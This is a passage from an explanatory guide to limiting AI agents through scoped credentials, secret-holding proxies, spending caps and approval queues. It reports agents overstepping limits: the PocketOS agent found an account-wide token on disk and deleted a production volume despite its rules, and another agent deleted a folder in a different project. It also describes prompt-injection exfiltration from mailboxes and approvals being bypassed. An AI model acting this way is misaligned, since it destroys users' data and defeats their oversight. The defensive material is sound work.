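Staging and production were separate environments, but the token covered Crane's whole account. Railway also offers project tokens, which work in only one environment of one project. With a staging token, the agent's request to delete a production volume should have failed. But the agent could search the disk for other credentials, so it was not limited to the ones someone had chosen for its task.

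PocketOS meant the token only for managing domains, but Crane and Railway disagree about whether a narrower one was available. Crane complains that every Railway token is "effectively root", meaning it has unlimited rights, and that he was not warned of this. Abdelwahab replies that "the right scope existed" but was not obvious to someone creating a token. Both are partly right, because Railway's narrower tokens limit which projects and environments the holder can act in, but not what the holder can do there. A writer for The Daily WTF, a website about software blunders, tried creating a project token and found no way to restrict it to certain actions. A token that can change a production domain can therefore also delete production volumes. The narrowest token for Crane's purpose would have protected his other projects and environments, but not the database he lost.

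Nothing enforced the agent's written rules. One that the agent quoted afterwards forbids destructive Git commands unless the user asks for them, but it doesn't mention cloud storage. Another was never to guess. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop destructive commands, but they didn't stop this one. A filter would have had difficulty recognising it because the agent used `curl`, a common program for sending web requests, most of which are harmless.

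Railway's documentation stated that "wiping a volume deletes all backups", so the backups Crane relied on were not separate from the data. Of the four separations, only the one between the data and the copies at the other site held, and Railway had set that up, not Crane.

### Accounts and credentials made for the agent

A narrow credential does little good if the agent can find a broad one in another folder. The user therefore has to run the agent somewhere without the old credentials, such as a container or virtual machine, and then add only what the task needs.

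One way to narrow an agent's credentials is to create an account that only the agent uses. On a service with user roles, the owner invites the agent as if it were a new colleague, gives it the weakest role that covers its task, then signs in to the new account and creates the agent's token. The service's logs then show which actions were the agent's.

This may be the best option on Railway too. According to Railway's *Public API*, an account token can do whatever its owner is authorised to do, so a token from an account with a weaker role should allow less. A reply in mariocodesforfun's *API Token Read Only Access* suggests the "deployer" role, but the owner still has to check what it permits. Railway's quick set-up for coding agents takes the opposite approach. In its example session, the agent reports that it is "signed in as you".

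An agent with a dedicated account can still damage everything the account can change, so the credential's scope should match the task. Someone who wants an agent to explain why a website is slow can give it a read-only credential for that site's logs. If the agent tries to restart or delete anything, the service refuses. Many services now offer narrow credentials. Twilio (2025), whose service sends text messages and makes calls for other companies' software, introduced keys that work only for chosen functions. For instance, a key for sending messages can't be used to manage phone numbers.

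The user should then test the credential by trying a forbidden action where it can do no harm, such as deleting an empty test project. If the forbidden action succeeds, the credential is broader than it looked. PocketOS could have discovered the problem with its domain token this way.

Read-only access prevents changes but not leaks. An agent with read-only access to a customer database can still copy every name in it. A credential limited to one project protects the others but still lets the agent delete everything in that project.

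Short expiry limits how long a credential is useful. The PocketOS token was long-lived and stayed on the disk until the agent found it. If it had expired an hour after its last legitimate use, it would no longer have worked by then. But expiry doesn't prevent misuse while the credential is valid, and the deletion took only nine seconds. Expiry can also interrupt a long job. Many services solve this by issuing a second credential that renews the first, and the user then has to keep the second one from the agent.

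Railway offers agents short-lived access through a server with a fixed set of tools. The user signs in through a browser and chooses which workspaces (groups of projects) and projects the agent may use, and no token stays on the disk. Railway (2026) had introduced a similar consent screen for other companies' apps in January, to replace copying and pasting keys. An agent can still use a permitted tool on the wrong project, and if it can also run shell commands, it can use any older token it finds. Abdelwahab's claim that the fixed tools make it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is therefore too strong.

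### A proxy that holds the secret

With a secret-injecting proxy, the agent can use a credential without ever holding it. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel include one for some credentials, and users can build their own. It works in five steps:

1. The user stores the real token outside the agent's environment, where only the proxy can read it.
2. The agent gets a placeholder, a meaningless text in place of the token.
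3. The agent sends its request to the proxy with the placeholder in it.
4. The proxy checks that the request is for the right service, replaces the placeholder with the real token and forwards the request.
5. The service answers, and the proxy passes the answer back to the agent.

If a prompt injection makes the agent send its credentials to a stranger, the stranger receives only the placeholder. Searching the agent's disk doesn't reveal the token either. The check in the fourth step is essential because a proxy that added the token to requests to any site would send it to whoever runs that site.

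The PocketOS agent could still have deleted the volume through a plain proxy that used the same token. To prevent that, the proxy also has to check what each request would do. For some services, it can tell from the web address and the type of request. Railway's API receives all instructions at one address, so the proxy has to read the instruction inside each request. If it forwarded only instructions for adding and removing domains, the agent could use Crane's account-wide token only for those tasks, which is all he thought the token allowed.

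That takes some programming. One request can contain several instructions, and the proxy must refuse the whole request if any of them is not on the list. The user must also update the list when the service changes its API. Although the agent never sees the token, it may still receive the database password if the proxy lets it use Railway's API to read variables, the settings where programs often keep their passwords.

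### Two email assistants

Suppose a user wants help with a crowded inbox. One assistant has a credential that can only read mail, while another has one that can also send and delete it.

| What goes wrong | Read-only assistant | Assistant that can send and delete |
|---|---|---|
| A mistake | Overlooks an urgent message, summarises it wrongly or suggests deleting the wrong one | Can also delete mail the user needs, or send a reply to the wrong person |
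| A prompt injection | Searches the mailbox for private information, misleads the user, and leaks what it finds if it has another way to send data | Can also email the information to the attacker, write to contacts in the user's name, and delete security warnings |

Read-only access greatly reduces the damage an email assistant can do by mistake. The assistant can still waste the user's time and give bad advice, but it can't move or delete mail. Summer Yue's mail would have stayed where it was if her agent had had only read access.

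Read-only access to a mailbox offers less protection after a prompt injection. Suppose a message contains a hidden instruction to find the latest bank statement and email it to a stranger. The mail service blocks the email, but if the assistant can also browse the web, it can send the contents to a website instead. Mailboxes are particularly sensitive because they receive login codes and password reset links, which may let someone who can read them take over other accounts. A read-only assistant therefore also needs a limited network connection. The user can also give it a separate mailbox and automatically forward only certain messages, such as newsletters and invoices, so that login codes never reach it.

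Many people want an assistant to prepare replies as well as summaries. For that it needs permission to save drafts, which some mail services grant only together with permission to send. The user can avoid granting both by keeping the credential read-only and having the assistant write its replies to a text file, but must then copy each one by hand.

### When the service offers only broad permissions

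Users can choose only from the permissions a service offers. Before the cloud provider DigitalOcean (2024) introduced custom scopes, its personal tokens could either read all of a team's resources or read and change all of them, so nobody could create a token that only updated a firewall. Twilio first offered restricted keys only in its US region.

Railway still lists no read-only token type. In sungkhum's *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?*, a thread from after the PocketOS incident, customers were still asking for keys with narrower scopes. Railway lets some customers control which people can enter which projects, but according to Railway's *Access groups*, this requires a contract with a committed spending level, which a small team may not have. These controls also don't restrict workspace tokens, which still reach every project in the workspace. Railway advises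 customers to share such a token only with people they would make administrators.

The blog Rentier Digital lists Cloudflare, GitHub, Stripe and others as services with fine-grained permissions, and recommends changing provider if a service has none. Failing that, it suggests using a proxy, replacing tokens often or using short-lived ones. It describes the fix as "always cheap compared to the alternative", which is more plausible for a new project than for a company like PocketOS, which would have to move a live database that its customers use every day. Of the substitutes, only a proxy that checks each instruction would have blocked the deletion while still allowing the domain token's intended use.

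Users can also arrange their projects to fit the available permissions. Because a Railway project token covers only one project, Crane could have put the database in a separate project and limited the token to the project with the web addresses, so that the token couldn't have deleted the database's volume. But the web service needs the database password and would normally keep it in its variables, where an agent with the project token might read it, log in to the database and delete the data.

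## Token budget monitors: 63 recorded overruns

An agent whose credential only lets it call a language model can't delete a database, but it can still run up a large bill. In July 2026 Reed Albergotti, the technology editor of the news site Semafor, returned from two weeks in Europe to find that OpenAI had been charging him $5 at a time, more than 20 times on some days. As he explains in *AI makes mistakes, too* (2026), he had asked Codex to revive an ambitious project, and the agent reviewed the same data over and over. It was running on a Mac mini that he used remotely, and he didn't check on it because his connection abroad was poor.

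Albergotti had never limited Codex's automatic top-ups, each of which bought another $5 of credit. The bill came to just under $500, and OpenAI gave no refund. A budget monitor counts an agent's tokens or spending and warns or stops it at a threshold. One that stopped Codex at $20 would have saved him most of that money.

### Why long sessions cost more than they appear to

Providers charge separately for input tokens, which the harness sends to the model, and output tokens, which the model writes. The harness normally resends the whole conversation with every call, so the user pays for a file when the agent reads it and again with each later call.

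Suppose a session starts with 10,000 input tokens, and each turn (here, one call to the model) adds 2,000. The second turn sends 12,000 tokens and the 200th sends 408,000. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total input over N turns, where P is the size of the first turn and T is the amount each turn adds:

N × P + N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 × T

Here that comes to 200 × 10,000 + 19,900 × 2,000, or 41.8 million tokens. At an example price of $4 per million, the session costs about $167, not counting output. If every turn had stayed as small as the first, it would have cost $8. The first turn costs 4 cents and the last $1.63, although both may look equally small on the screen.

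Because the second part of the formula grows with the square of N, a session of 400 turns would use almost four times as many tokens as one of 200. Splitting the 200 turns into four sessions of 50 would reduce the total to 11.8 million tokens and the cost to about $47, if each session could start from the same 10,000 tokens.

Caching can greatly reduce the bill. The provider stores the part of the conversation it has already processed and charges less when the harness sends it again. In *Token Budgets*, Khan (2026) reports that Anthropic charges a tenth of the normal price for cached input. If that discount applied to all the repeated text, the 200-turn session would cost about $18 instead of $167. Real savings are usually smaller because caches expire and a change to earlier text makes the stored version unusable.

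The harness can also shorten the history. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues with two providers, keeping every old tool result cost 21% to 36% more than deleting the old results or replacing them with short summaries. But when a task depended on earlier results, agents whose old results were deleted succeeded in only 2 of 12 attempts with each provider, while agents with summaries succeeded in 10 with one provider and 11 with the other. A summary can still lose a user's rule, as apparently happened with Summer Yue's agent.

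An agent can be expensive even when it has nothing to do. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a regular check for waiting tasks such as reminders. Notebookcheck describes a user whose agent sent its entire 120,000-token context to Claude Opus every 30 minutes. Each check cost about $0.75, and about 25 checks in one night cost $18.75. Left on all day, the heartbeat would have cost about $250 a week. The user paid $6.25 per million input tokens, and at that price the 200-turn session would cost $261.

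In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a developer reports spending over $400 in a week on Claude through OpenClaw. He blames the large context that every new session loads and the subagents that OpenClaw runs in parallel.

### What 63 overruns have in common

Khan, an independent researcher, searched the public issue trackers of 21 agent projects for reports of unexpected costs between 2023 and April 2026. He kept 110 entries. Of these, 63 are confirmed incidents in which a user reported an overrun. In another 28, maintainers acknowledged that a spending limit was missing or broken. Fourteen are requests for such a limit, and five are borderline.

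Khan sorted all 110 entries by mechanism. The largest group, with 27 entries, is retry loops, where an agent or its harness keeps repeating a failing step. Another 22 entries concern poor cost visibility, where the software counted usage wrongly or didn't show it. Growing context and growing storage account for 13 entries each. Twelve entries involve projects with no overall spending limit or a faulty one, and 11 involve several agents overspending a shared budget.

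One user lost about $2,150, the largest reported loss. A Claude Code user spent $235 in four days because a fault made compaction repeat. In another project, a component that monitored the agent's work sent up to 2 million tokens to a model in one call, which would cost $8 at $4 per million. Developers often fixed such faults within a day or two of the report, but Khan found no case in which they prevented overruns before at least one user had paid for one.

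The catalogue shows that many independent projects have had this problem, but not how common it is. Khan chose projects partly because their users had complained about costs, and he left out small projects and products without a public issue tracker, such as Cursor. He also examined 20 popular projects chosen without regard to cost and found similar reports in 12 of them, so the problem is less likely to be limited to the first 21. However, only one person classified these reports.

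The ranking of mechanisms is less reliable than the count of incidents. Two people agreed well on whether an entry was a confirmed incident, scoring 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. They scored only 0.44 on the mechanisms, and even that figure contradicts a passage in the paper stating that nobody measured agreement on them. Many incidents fit several groups. For example, an agent that retries a failing step also lengthens its own conversation, so each attempt uses more tokens than the one before.

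### Alerts, and balances that refill themselves

The weakest monitor is an alert, a message that spending has passed a threshold. OpenAI's *Spend limits* states that alerts "do not enforce a cap", so the agent keeps spending until the user reads the message and intervenes.

In *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, Churchill (2026) retells a case from a report by Google Cloud and the security company Mandiant. A financial company's accounting agent repeatedly tried to repair a damaged record. It made more than 15,000 API calls in under an hour and ran up a bill of about $50,000, or over $800 a minute. Few home users could spend at that rate, but the case shows why someone who is asleep or travelling needs a limit that works without them.

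A prepaid balance caps spending with no software to set up, but only if automatic refills are switched off. According to Mint's *This CEO's AI agent burned $1,000 while he was having dinner*, Branden Jenkins, who runs the software company Maxio, checked his phone at dinner and found that a weekend of coding with Claude had cost $1,000. His account bought another $1,000 of credit whenever the balance ran low, without his approval.

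An alert is still useful as an early warning before usage reaches the cap. Digital Matters' *AI API Spending Limits* (2026) suggests setting it at about half the cap, which gives the user time to find out whether the agent is stuck or the job is bigger than expected.

### A counter that checks before each call

A counter inside the agent's program can stop the agent without waiting for a person. The safest version applies this rule before every call:

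refuse if spent + reserved + estimated next call > cap

"Spent" is the cost of finished calls, and "reserved" is money set aside for calls still running. The program estimates the cost of the next call by counting the input tokens and assuming the model will write the longest answer the settings allow.

Suppose the cap is $10 and the agent has spent $9.30. The next call has 100,000 input tokens, which cost $0.40 at $4 per million, and may produce up to 8,000 output tokens, which would cost $0.16 at $20 per million. The total could reach $9.86, which is under the cap, so the program reserves $0.56 and allows the call. If the answer is only 1,000 tokens long, the call costs $0.42, and the program releases the other $0.14. The agent has then spent $9.72. The following call would need about $0.57, so the program refuses it and leaves $0.28 unspent.

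Many counters check spending only after a call returns. Such a counter would have allowed the last call because $9.72 is below $10. Khan compared the two approaches on an agent stuck in a retry loop with a cap of $0.02. Two systems that checked after each call exceeded the cap in all 30 runs, as did three that limited the number of steps instead of the money. His own counter, which reserves money before each call, never exceeded it. A four-line Python counter with the same estimates also stayed under its cap in all 30 runs, so a careful user can write one without special software.

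For one agent, the difference is usually a single call. Going over a $10 cap by 29 cents, as in this example, does little harm, and a simple counter that checks late is much better than none. Checking late matters more when a single call can be very large, like the one with 2 million tokens.

Limiting the number of steps is a poor substitute because steps vary so much in price. In another of Khan's tests, spending under step limits reached 1,395% of the intended amount. Step limits also stop useful work. Zhang and colleagues tested a limit of five consecutive tool-using turns on 60 ordinary jobs that needed eight to twelve steps, and it interrupted all 60.

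### Why the estimate is hard

A monitor has to estimate what a call will cost because the exact cost isn't known until the provider answers. An estimate that is too low lets the agent exceed the cap, and one that is too high stops it early. Khan's standard method estimates tokens from the length of the text and adds a safety margin. On average, it reserved 6.2 times the real cost. In a trial with 40 tasks and a cap of $0.05, it allowed 22 tasks and refused the other 18, although the agent had spent only about $0.04.

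A method that adjusts its estimates based on past calls typically reserved about twice the actual cost. Asking the provider to count the tokens first brought the reservation close to the actual cost but added one to two seconds to each call. A user with a generous budget can accept the rougher estimate, since the provider bills the actual cost, not the amount reserved.

Reasoning models make the estimate much harder. They write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the provider charges for these reasoning tokens without showing them all to the user. Khan reports that they can amount to 5 to 50 times the visible answer, and that the usual limit on the answer's length doesn't reliably cover them. His guarantee therefore doesn't hold for such models. He recommends first using the provider's settings to restrict how much the model reasons, then reserving enough for the reasoning they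 allow.

A counter also depends on the usage figures the provider returns. These can be missing or wrong, and if the user cancels an answer halfway, the final figure may never arrive. Khan simulated a provider that reported only half of the true cost, and 666 of 1,000 sessions went over the cap, by 14% on average. When the provider reported only a fifth, every session went over the cap. Occasionally comparing the counter with the provider's billing page reveals such errors.

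### Five agents and one dollar

A counter that works for one agent can fail when several agents share it. Suppose a main agent has spent $9 of a $10 budget and starts five subagents at once. Each subagent checks the counter before making a call that costs $0.80. The counter shows $1 left, so all five pass. When the calls return, they add $4 and bring the total to $13.

Programmers call this a race, because the result depends on which step happens first. Every subagent checked the budget correctly, but none had recorded its spending when the others checked. A lock fixes this by making the check and the reservation a single step that only one subagent can do at a time. The first subagent reserves $0.80 and the counter rises to $9.80. The second would bring it to $10.60, so the program refuses it and the other three.

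Khan reproduced this with three subagents that each made one call. He also tried splitting the budget equally among them beforehand. The amounts in this table are in millionths of a dollar.

| How the subagents share the budget | Cap | Subagents that ran | Total spent | Runs over the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One counter without a lock | 600 | 3 of 3 | 690 | 30 of 30 |
| One counter with a lock | 600 | 1 of 3 | 230 | 0 of 30 |
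| Equal shares | 600 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Equal shares | 1,000 | 3 of 3 | 690 | 0 of 30 |

The table also shows that a cautious estimate can block calls that would have fitted under the cap. Each call used 230, so two would have fitted under the cap of 600, but the program reserved 310 for each, or 620 in total. With equal shares of 200, no subagent could start.

Khan used a setting that makes a model give almost the same answer every time, so each row is close to one run repeated and the 30 runs are not independent evidence. The test shows that the race happens and that a lock prevents it, but it doesn't measure how often the race occurs in real programs. His own software, written in the programming language Rust, gives stronger protection than a lock because a program that shares a budget unsafely doesn't compile and so can't run. Most agent projects use Python, where the programmer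 has to remember to add the lock.

### A proxy between the agent and the model

A counter covers only the calls that go through it. If the user starts a second harness with the same API key, the first harness's counter doesn't include the second one's calls. An agent that can edit its own harness could also change the counter, perhaps while trying to fix the error that stopped it.

A proxy avoids both problems if it runs where the agent can't change it. LiteLLM, a widely used proxy, forwards calls to models from many companies. The user stores the real API key in the proxy and gives each agent a separate virtual key, which works only there and has its own budget. When an agent uses up its budget, LiteLLM refuses its calls, but other agents can keep working. It can also add up spending across several providers, which no single provider can do.

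In Khan's comparison, LiteLLM was one of the two systems that checked the budget after each call, so it too exceeded the cap in all 30 runs. With a $10 budget and 50-cent calls, a single agent would go over by at most one call, and several agents running at once would go over by at most one call each. Users can allow for this by setting the budget slightly below what they can afford.

An agent can also bypass the proxy if it can find the real key elsewhere on the disk, as the PocketOS agent found its token, and no firewall blocks direct connections to the model provider.

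### Hard caps at the provider

The strongest monitor is a hard cap at the provider, because the company that charges for the calls also refuses them once the cap is reached. Neither a faulty program nor an agent that has found the real key can get past it, as long as the key's account doesn't allow changes to the limit. Digital Matters compared the options in the providers' documentation on 21 October 2026.

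| Service | Hard cap | What happens at the cap |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monthly, for the organisation or one project | Calls fail with error 429 |
| Anthropic | For the organisation or one workspace | Calls fail with error 400 |
| Google AI Studio | Monthly, for one project; experimental | Google's billing guide doesn't specify |
| Google Cloud Billing | For one service in one project | Google pauses new use of the service until someone lifts the cap |

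According to OpenAI, users who enter a monthly limit must also turn on the setting "Enforce a hard limit" for the limit to stop spending. At Anthropic, new accounts have a default workspace that can't have its own limit, so Guildwise HQ's *Provider spend caps as the last brake for an AI agent team* (2026) recommends creating a named workspace and moving the agent's key there. The cap applies to everything in the project or workspace, so an agent that shares one with a customer's website can use up the cap and disable the website's AI features too.

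OpenAI has changed how its spending limits work more than once. The project limits it introduced in May 2024 rejected calls above the monthly amount, and Willison (2024) welcomed this as protection against "accidental bankruptcy". Later, according to a user quoting OpenAI in the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, project budgets became "soft spending thresholds" and calls continued past them. By May 2026, users in *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing* could no longer change their old limits and didn't know whether these still applied. OpenAI introduced the present hard limits after that. Anyone who set a limit some time ago should check what it does now.

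A provider's cap can also act late. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API usage and spend limits* explains that a hard limit stops calls once "tracked spend" reaches the chosen amount, and tracked spend may lag behind real spending. In the thread *Project limits not being respected*, a user wrote that usage data sometimes arrives with a delay, which could let calls through after the limit. This was one person's observation when OpenAI had no hard limit, and the user gave no figure. Lowering the limit may not help immediately either, because changes can take time to apply, according to OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors*. In an emergency, stopping the agent or revoking its key is a better option.

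Even an hour's delay would be bearable for a single agent that spends a few dollars an hour, but a user running a group of subagents should set the cap below what they can afford.

The provider's cap is especially important for OpenClaw because, according to Kilo's *Reduce API costs*, it has no built-in hard cap in dollars. In *The OpenClaw Hardening Checklist*, Anderson (2026) advises users to give the agent its own key with a hard limit of $50 a month and to switch off the heartbeat unless they need it. Both steps matter because the heartbeat that Notebookcheck describes would cost $36 a day and use up the $50 in less than a day and a half, leaving the agent unable to run for the rest of the month.

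Monthly caps limit the total loss, but one night's overrun can use up the whole month's budget. A counter or proxy with a smaller limit for each session or day addresses this, with the provider's cap as a backup. Someone who can set up only one of them should choose the provider's cap, because it takes a few minutes and covers every program that uses the account.

### Limits that respond to what the agent is doing

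A fixed cap can't distinguish an agent stuck in a loop from one in the middle of a long job. Zhang and colleagues tested limits that are better at telling them apart. They focused mainly on hostile tools that return far too much text to run up a user's bill, but some of their defences also suit ordinary faults.

The growth test measures how much the input has grown since the previous call. In the middle of three settings, it stops the agent if the input has grown by more than 10,000 tokens, or by more than 2,000 tokens and more than three times the size of the first input. For example, the second condition applies if a session starts with 2,000 tokens and one tool result adds 7,000.

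The researchers replayed recorded attacks of six types. For five of the types, the growth test stopped the agent at the second or third call, whereas the other limits needed four to six calls. It interrupted only 2 of 1,050 harmless runs. A coding agent that reads long files might trigger it more often, since a single file can exceed 10,000 tokens.

The growth test would not have stopped the $167 session, because each turn added only 2,000 tokens. To catch slow growth, the researchers added a cost cut-off, which ends the session when spending passes $0.05, $0.10 or $0.50, depending on how strict the user wants to be. The cut-off checks spending after each call, so it prevents the next call but not the one that went over the limit. These amounts suited short test tasks, and the researchers tell users to choose their own.

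A fixed cut-off of $0.10 was too tight for longer jobs. In a test with 24 tasks on the model Mistral Small 4, agents finished 13, and the cut-off interrupted nine. The researchers then tried a budget that grew with progress. It started at $0.10 and could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 once a separate program had confirmed that the agent had completed certain steps. The agent's own claims of progress didn't count. With this budget, agents finished 22 of the 24 tasks with no interruptions, and the average cost rose from $0.099 to $0.113.

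Part of the improvement may have come from the extra money alone. The researchers didn't test a fixed cap of $0.16, which might have let just as many tasks finish. But when the extra money depends on progress, an agent that achieves nothing still stops at $0.10. Home users can copy the idea when a program can check the work. For example, a script could give a coding agent $2 to start with and another $2 each time more of the project's tests pass, as long as the agent can't edit the tests.

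### Unusual spending as an alarm

Spending can also reveal problems that have little to do with the budget. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* describes a small Mexican software company that normally paid $180 a month for Google's Gemini models. Someone apparently stole its key and ran up $82,314 in 48 hours. One of the developers complained that Google had no automatic freeze for such a jump.

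A simple alarm could have caught this. The company normally spent about $6 a day, while the thief spent an average of roughly $1,700 an hour. An alarm set at ten times the normal daily spending would have gone off after about two minutes if the spending figures had been up to date. The alarm would also need to suspend the key automatically, since the owner might not see a message for hours.

An alarm of this kind works well against stolen keys and sudden loops, because both sharply raise the rate of spending. It works less well against waste that was there from the start. The OpenClaw heartbeat cost the same every half hour, so an alarm that used the first night as its baseline would never have gone off. A large but legitimate job, such as converting an old project to a new programming language, can cause a false alarm. Keeping a separate key for each agent helps, because a jump on a key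 that only sorts email is more suspicious than the same jump on a shared one.

Spending is a very poor indicator of damage to files or data. A model call that produces a command to delete a folder costs about the same as one that produces a command to list its contents. Craig's agent needed a single script for its 103-second deletion, and the PocketOS agent needed a single web request, so both would have stayed far below any sensible budget. A prompt injection that leaks a password costs just as little.

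A budget for model calls also doesn't cover anything else the agent can buy. If the agent has a key to a cloud provider and rents a large server, the provider bills the user separately. The user needs a separate spending limit with that provider, or a key that can't rent anything.

### When the money runs out halfway through a job

A hard cap can stop an agent between any two calls. The agent may have renamed a function in half of a project's files, so the program no longer runs. It may have sent 30 of 50 invitations without recording which. The model can't tidy up or write a summary, because that would take another call. The cap also doesn't end commands that are already running. A test server may keep running, and a rented computer keeps costing money until someone switches it off.

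The harness may also respond badly, because many programs automatically retry failed calls. Retrying makes sense when a provider is briefly overloaded, but not when a budget is empty. OpenAI uses error 429 for both, while Anthropic uses 400 for a customer-set limit, so the program has to read the error message as well as the code. If the budget is empty, Guildwise HQ recommends that the program stop, save the state of the task and notify the owner.

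A user can avoid most of this by setting two thresholds. At $8 of a $10 budget, for instance, the harness could instruct the agent to start nothing new, bring the files into a working state and write down what remains. The agent may ignore that instruction, but the hard cap at $10 still applies. Those last steps take several calls, and the remaining $2 must cover them at the size the conversation has reached by then. Late in the 200-turn session, when each call costs over $1.60, it would cover only one.

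Saving work after each step helps however the agent stops. A coding agent can commit its changes to Git, and one that sends invitations can record each name once the message is sent. Before restarting, the user should check the logs to find out why the money ran out, because if the agent was in a loop, raising the cap only pays for more looping. CoClaw's *OpenClaw Cost and Guardrails Checklist* recommends stopping the agent first, then keeping its logs and state, and going back to a configuration that worked if necessary.

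The user can easily test the whole arrangement by setting a cap of a few cents on a separate project, giving the agent a harmless job that costs more, and checking whether the agent stops, what message arrives and what state the files are in. If the cap turns out to be only an alert, the user will lose much less money by finding out this way than by discovering it after two weeks away.

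## Approval queues: how users build them and how they answer

An approval queue holds an agent's proposed actions until a person allows or denies them. It can stop an email that leaks a password, which a spending limit won't stop because the email costs almost nothing to send. When Claude Code asks in the terminal whether it may run a command, it is using an approval queue that holds one action.

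### Six parts of a queue

OpenClaw has a queue for the shell commands its agent wants to run on the user's computer. According to OpenClaw, it has these parts.

| Part | Purpose | In OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | Decides which actions must wait | Never ask, ask about commands that are not on the allowlist, or always ask |
| Record | Stores the exact action | The command, the folder it runs in and the agent's session |
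| Message | Tells the user about the request | A card in the browser interface, an app or a chat |
| Decision | Settles the request | Allow once, always allow or deny |
| Time limit | Ends the wait | A deadline for each request |
| Default | Applies if nobody answers | Deny, unless the user changes it |

OpenClaw's approval prompts are off by default, so the user has to switch the queue on. One way is to stop the Gateway and run `openclaw exec-policy preset cautious`. Commands on the user's allowlist then run immediately. Other commands wait for approval, and OpenClaw refuses them if nobody answers.

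The agent must not be able to answer its own approval requests. On a Mac, OpenClaw keeps the approval window out of the agent's screenshots and blocks the agent's built-in mouse and keyboard control while a request is waiting. These guards don't cover browser automation or other companies' automation programs, so the maintainers advise against combining approvals with unrestricted control of the computer if the user doesn't trust the model.

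### An email at 3 a.m.

Suppose a user asks an agent to chase unpaid invoices, then goes to bed. The queue holds every outgoing email for up to 30 minutes. At 3 a.m. the agent calls its mail tool with an address, a message body and an attachment. The harness stores the request and sends a notification to the user's phone, which is on silent. At 3:30 the 30-minute limit passes without a reply.

If the queue refuses on timeout, the harness reports to the agent that the email was not sent, and the agent can move on to the next invoice. The user finds the expired request in the morning, and the reminder is a few hours late, which rarely matters. If the user taps "Allow" at seven, the queue should still not send the email, because the customer may have paid in the meantime. OpenClaw rejects late approvals, so the agent has to request approval again.

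If the queue approves requests that time out, it protects the user only while they are awake and near the phone. Here, the email goes out at 3:30, which saves a few hours if the reminder is correct. But the agent may have picked the wrong customer, or a hidden instruction in an invoice may have led it to attach the whole customer list. The user finds out at breakfast, too late to take the email back.

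OpenClaw's setting for this is `askFallback`. With `deny`, it blocks the command. With `allowlist`, it runs the command only if the allowlist permits it. With `full`, the command runs unless another rule blocks it. The setting also applies when no connected device can display the request.

OpenClaw never sends approval requests from scheduled jobs to chat channels, because a nightly job would produce the same request every night. If no OpenClaw app or browser interface is connected, it refuses the request immediately. A 3 a.m. job could therefore stop at its first approval request, even if its user normally approves commands through Discord.

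When a request times out, refusing is the better default for any action the user can't undo. Allowing on timeout makes sense only for actions that are safe without approval, and those hardly need to be queued.

### Approvals by Discord message

Lucas Czekaj, who contributed code to OpenClaw, built a way to answer its approval requests from Discord. According to his notes on the change, the program connects to the Gateway and waits for new requests. It then sends a private message with details of the command and three buttons: "Allow once", "Always allow" and "Deny". The owner chooses which Discord accounts receive these messages and can limit the messages to certain agents or sessions.

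The program handles only the message and the buttons, while the Gateway stores the request and decides whether the command may run. If Discord is down or the program crashes, no approval arrives and the Gateway refuses the command by default. Anyone building their own queue can copy this separation by requiring a recorded "yes" before the action runs, so that a fault delays the agent instead of letting it continue.

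Whoever controls the Discord account can approve commands on the computer, so the account needs a strong login and the agent should have no access to it.

### When the approved action is not the one that runs

The computer may carry out a different action from the one the user approved. For example, the user allows the agent to run `backup.sh`, but the file's contents change before the command starts. The name on the approval card is still correct, but the script now does something else.

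OpenClaw reduces this risk by running the stored command and ignoring later edits to the request. If the command runs a script, OpenClaw also tries to record the script file, and it refuses to continue if the file has changed. If a command loads several files or chooses them only while running, OpenClaw refuses it even after approval, because it can't determine exactly what the user approved. This is safer, but some ordinary build commands can't go through the queue.

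The description on the card can also be wrong. If the agent writes it, the user approves the agent's account of the action, and that account may leave something out.

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, compare this with online payments. Under European rules, the code that confirms a payment is valid only for the amount and payee shown to the payer, so changing either makes it useless. The researchers built a gateway that applies the same principle to agents:

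1. The agent sends its proposed action to the gateway, which runs on a separate computer.
2. The gateway turns the action into a standard description that includes every detail, such as all the recipients of an email.
3. The gateway writes the approval card from this description. The agent's own explanation appears only in a box marked as untrusted.
4. The user approves with a passkey, a login key stored on their phone. The phone signs a digest, which is a short fingerprint of the description.
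5. The gateway carries out the stored action once, provided the approval has not expired.

If any detail changes, the fingerprint changes too and the signature no longer matches.

To test the card, the researchers used 15 language models as approvers. In one example, the user had asked the agent to email a report to their boss, but the email had an extra recipient that the agent's description didn't mention. All 15 models approved the email when they saw the agent's description and refused it when they saw the gateway's card. Across the wider test, the card raised the share of attacks the models caught from 30% to 98%. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material.

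The researchers tested no people, so the results don't show how often a tired user would notice the extra recipient. They also found no measurable benefit from a second device over a trustworthy card on the agent's own computer. A home user can therefore start with a harness that writes the card from the real action, and add the phone later.

OpenClaw can show such facts for some actions. An email card might read "Send to 3 recipients via email (external)" and name two of them, followed by "+1 more". The software that requests the approval has to supply these facts. If it doesn't, the card looks the same as before. A shortened list can also leave out the address the user most needs to see.

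Kodathala and colleagues examined ten harnesses and similar systems. In four of the eight they could check, an action could still change after approval.

### What "always allow" covers

Suppose an assistant asks to email a product brochure to a customer, and the user clicks "Always Allow" to avoid being asked again. In many harnesses, the assistant can then send any file to any address, because the permission applies to every use of the email tool.

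Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, measured how much such permissions let through. They collected 50 work sessions, containing 1,435 tool calls, from six developers at two companies. In 291 of these, the agent went beyond what the user had approved earlier in the session. In one case, an agent working in one project's folder deleted a folder in another project. A permanent permission for the tool would have let all 291 calls through without the user being asked.

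The figure shows how often a single click permits calls that the user had not seen when clicking. Many of these calls may have been harmless or even wanted, so the figure is not a count of accidents.

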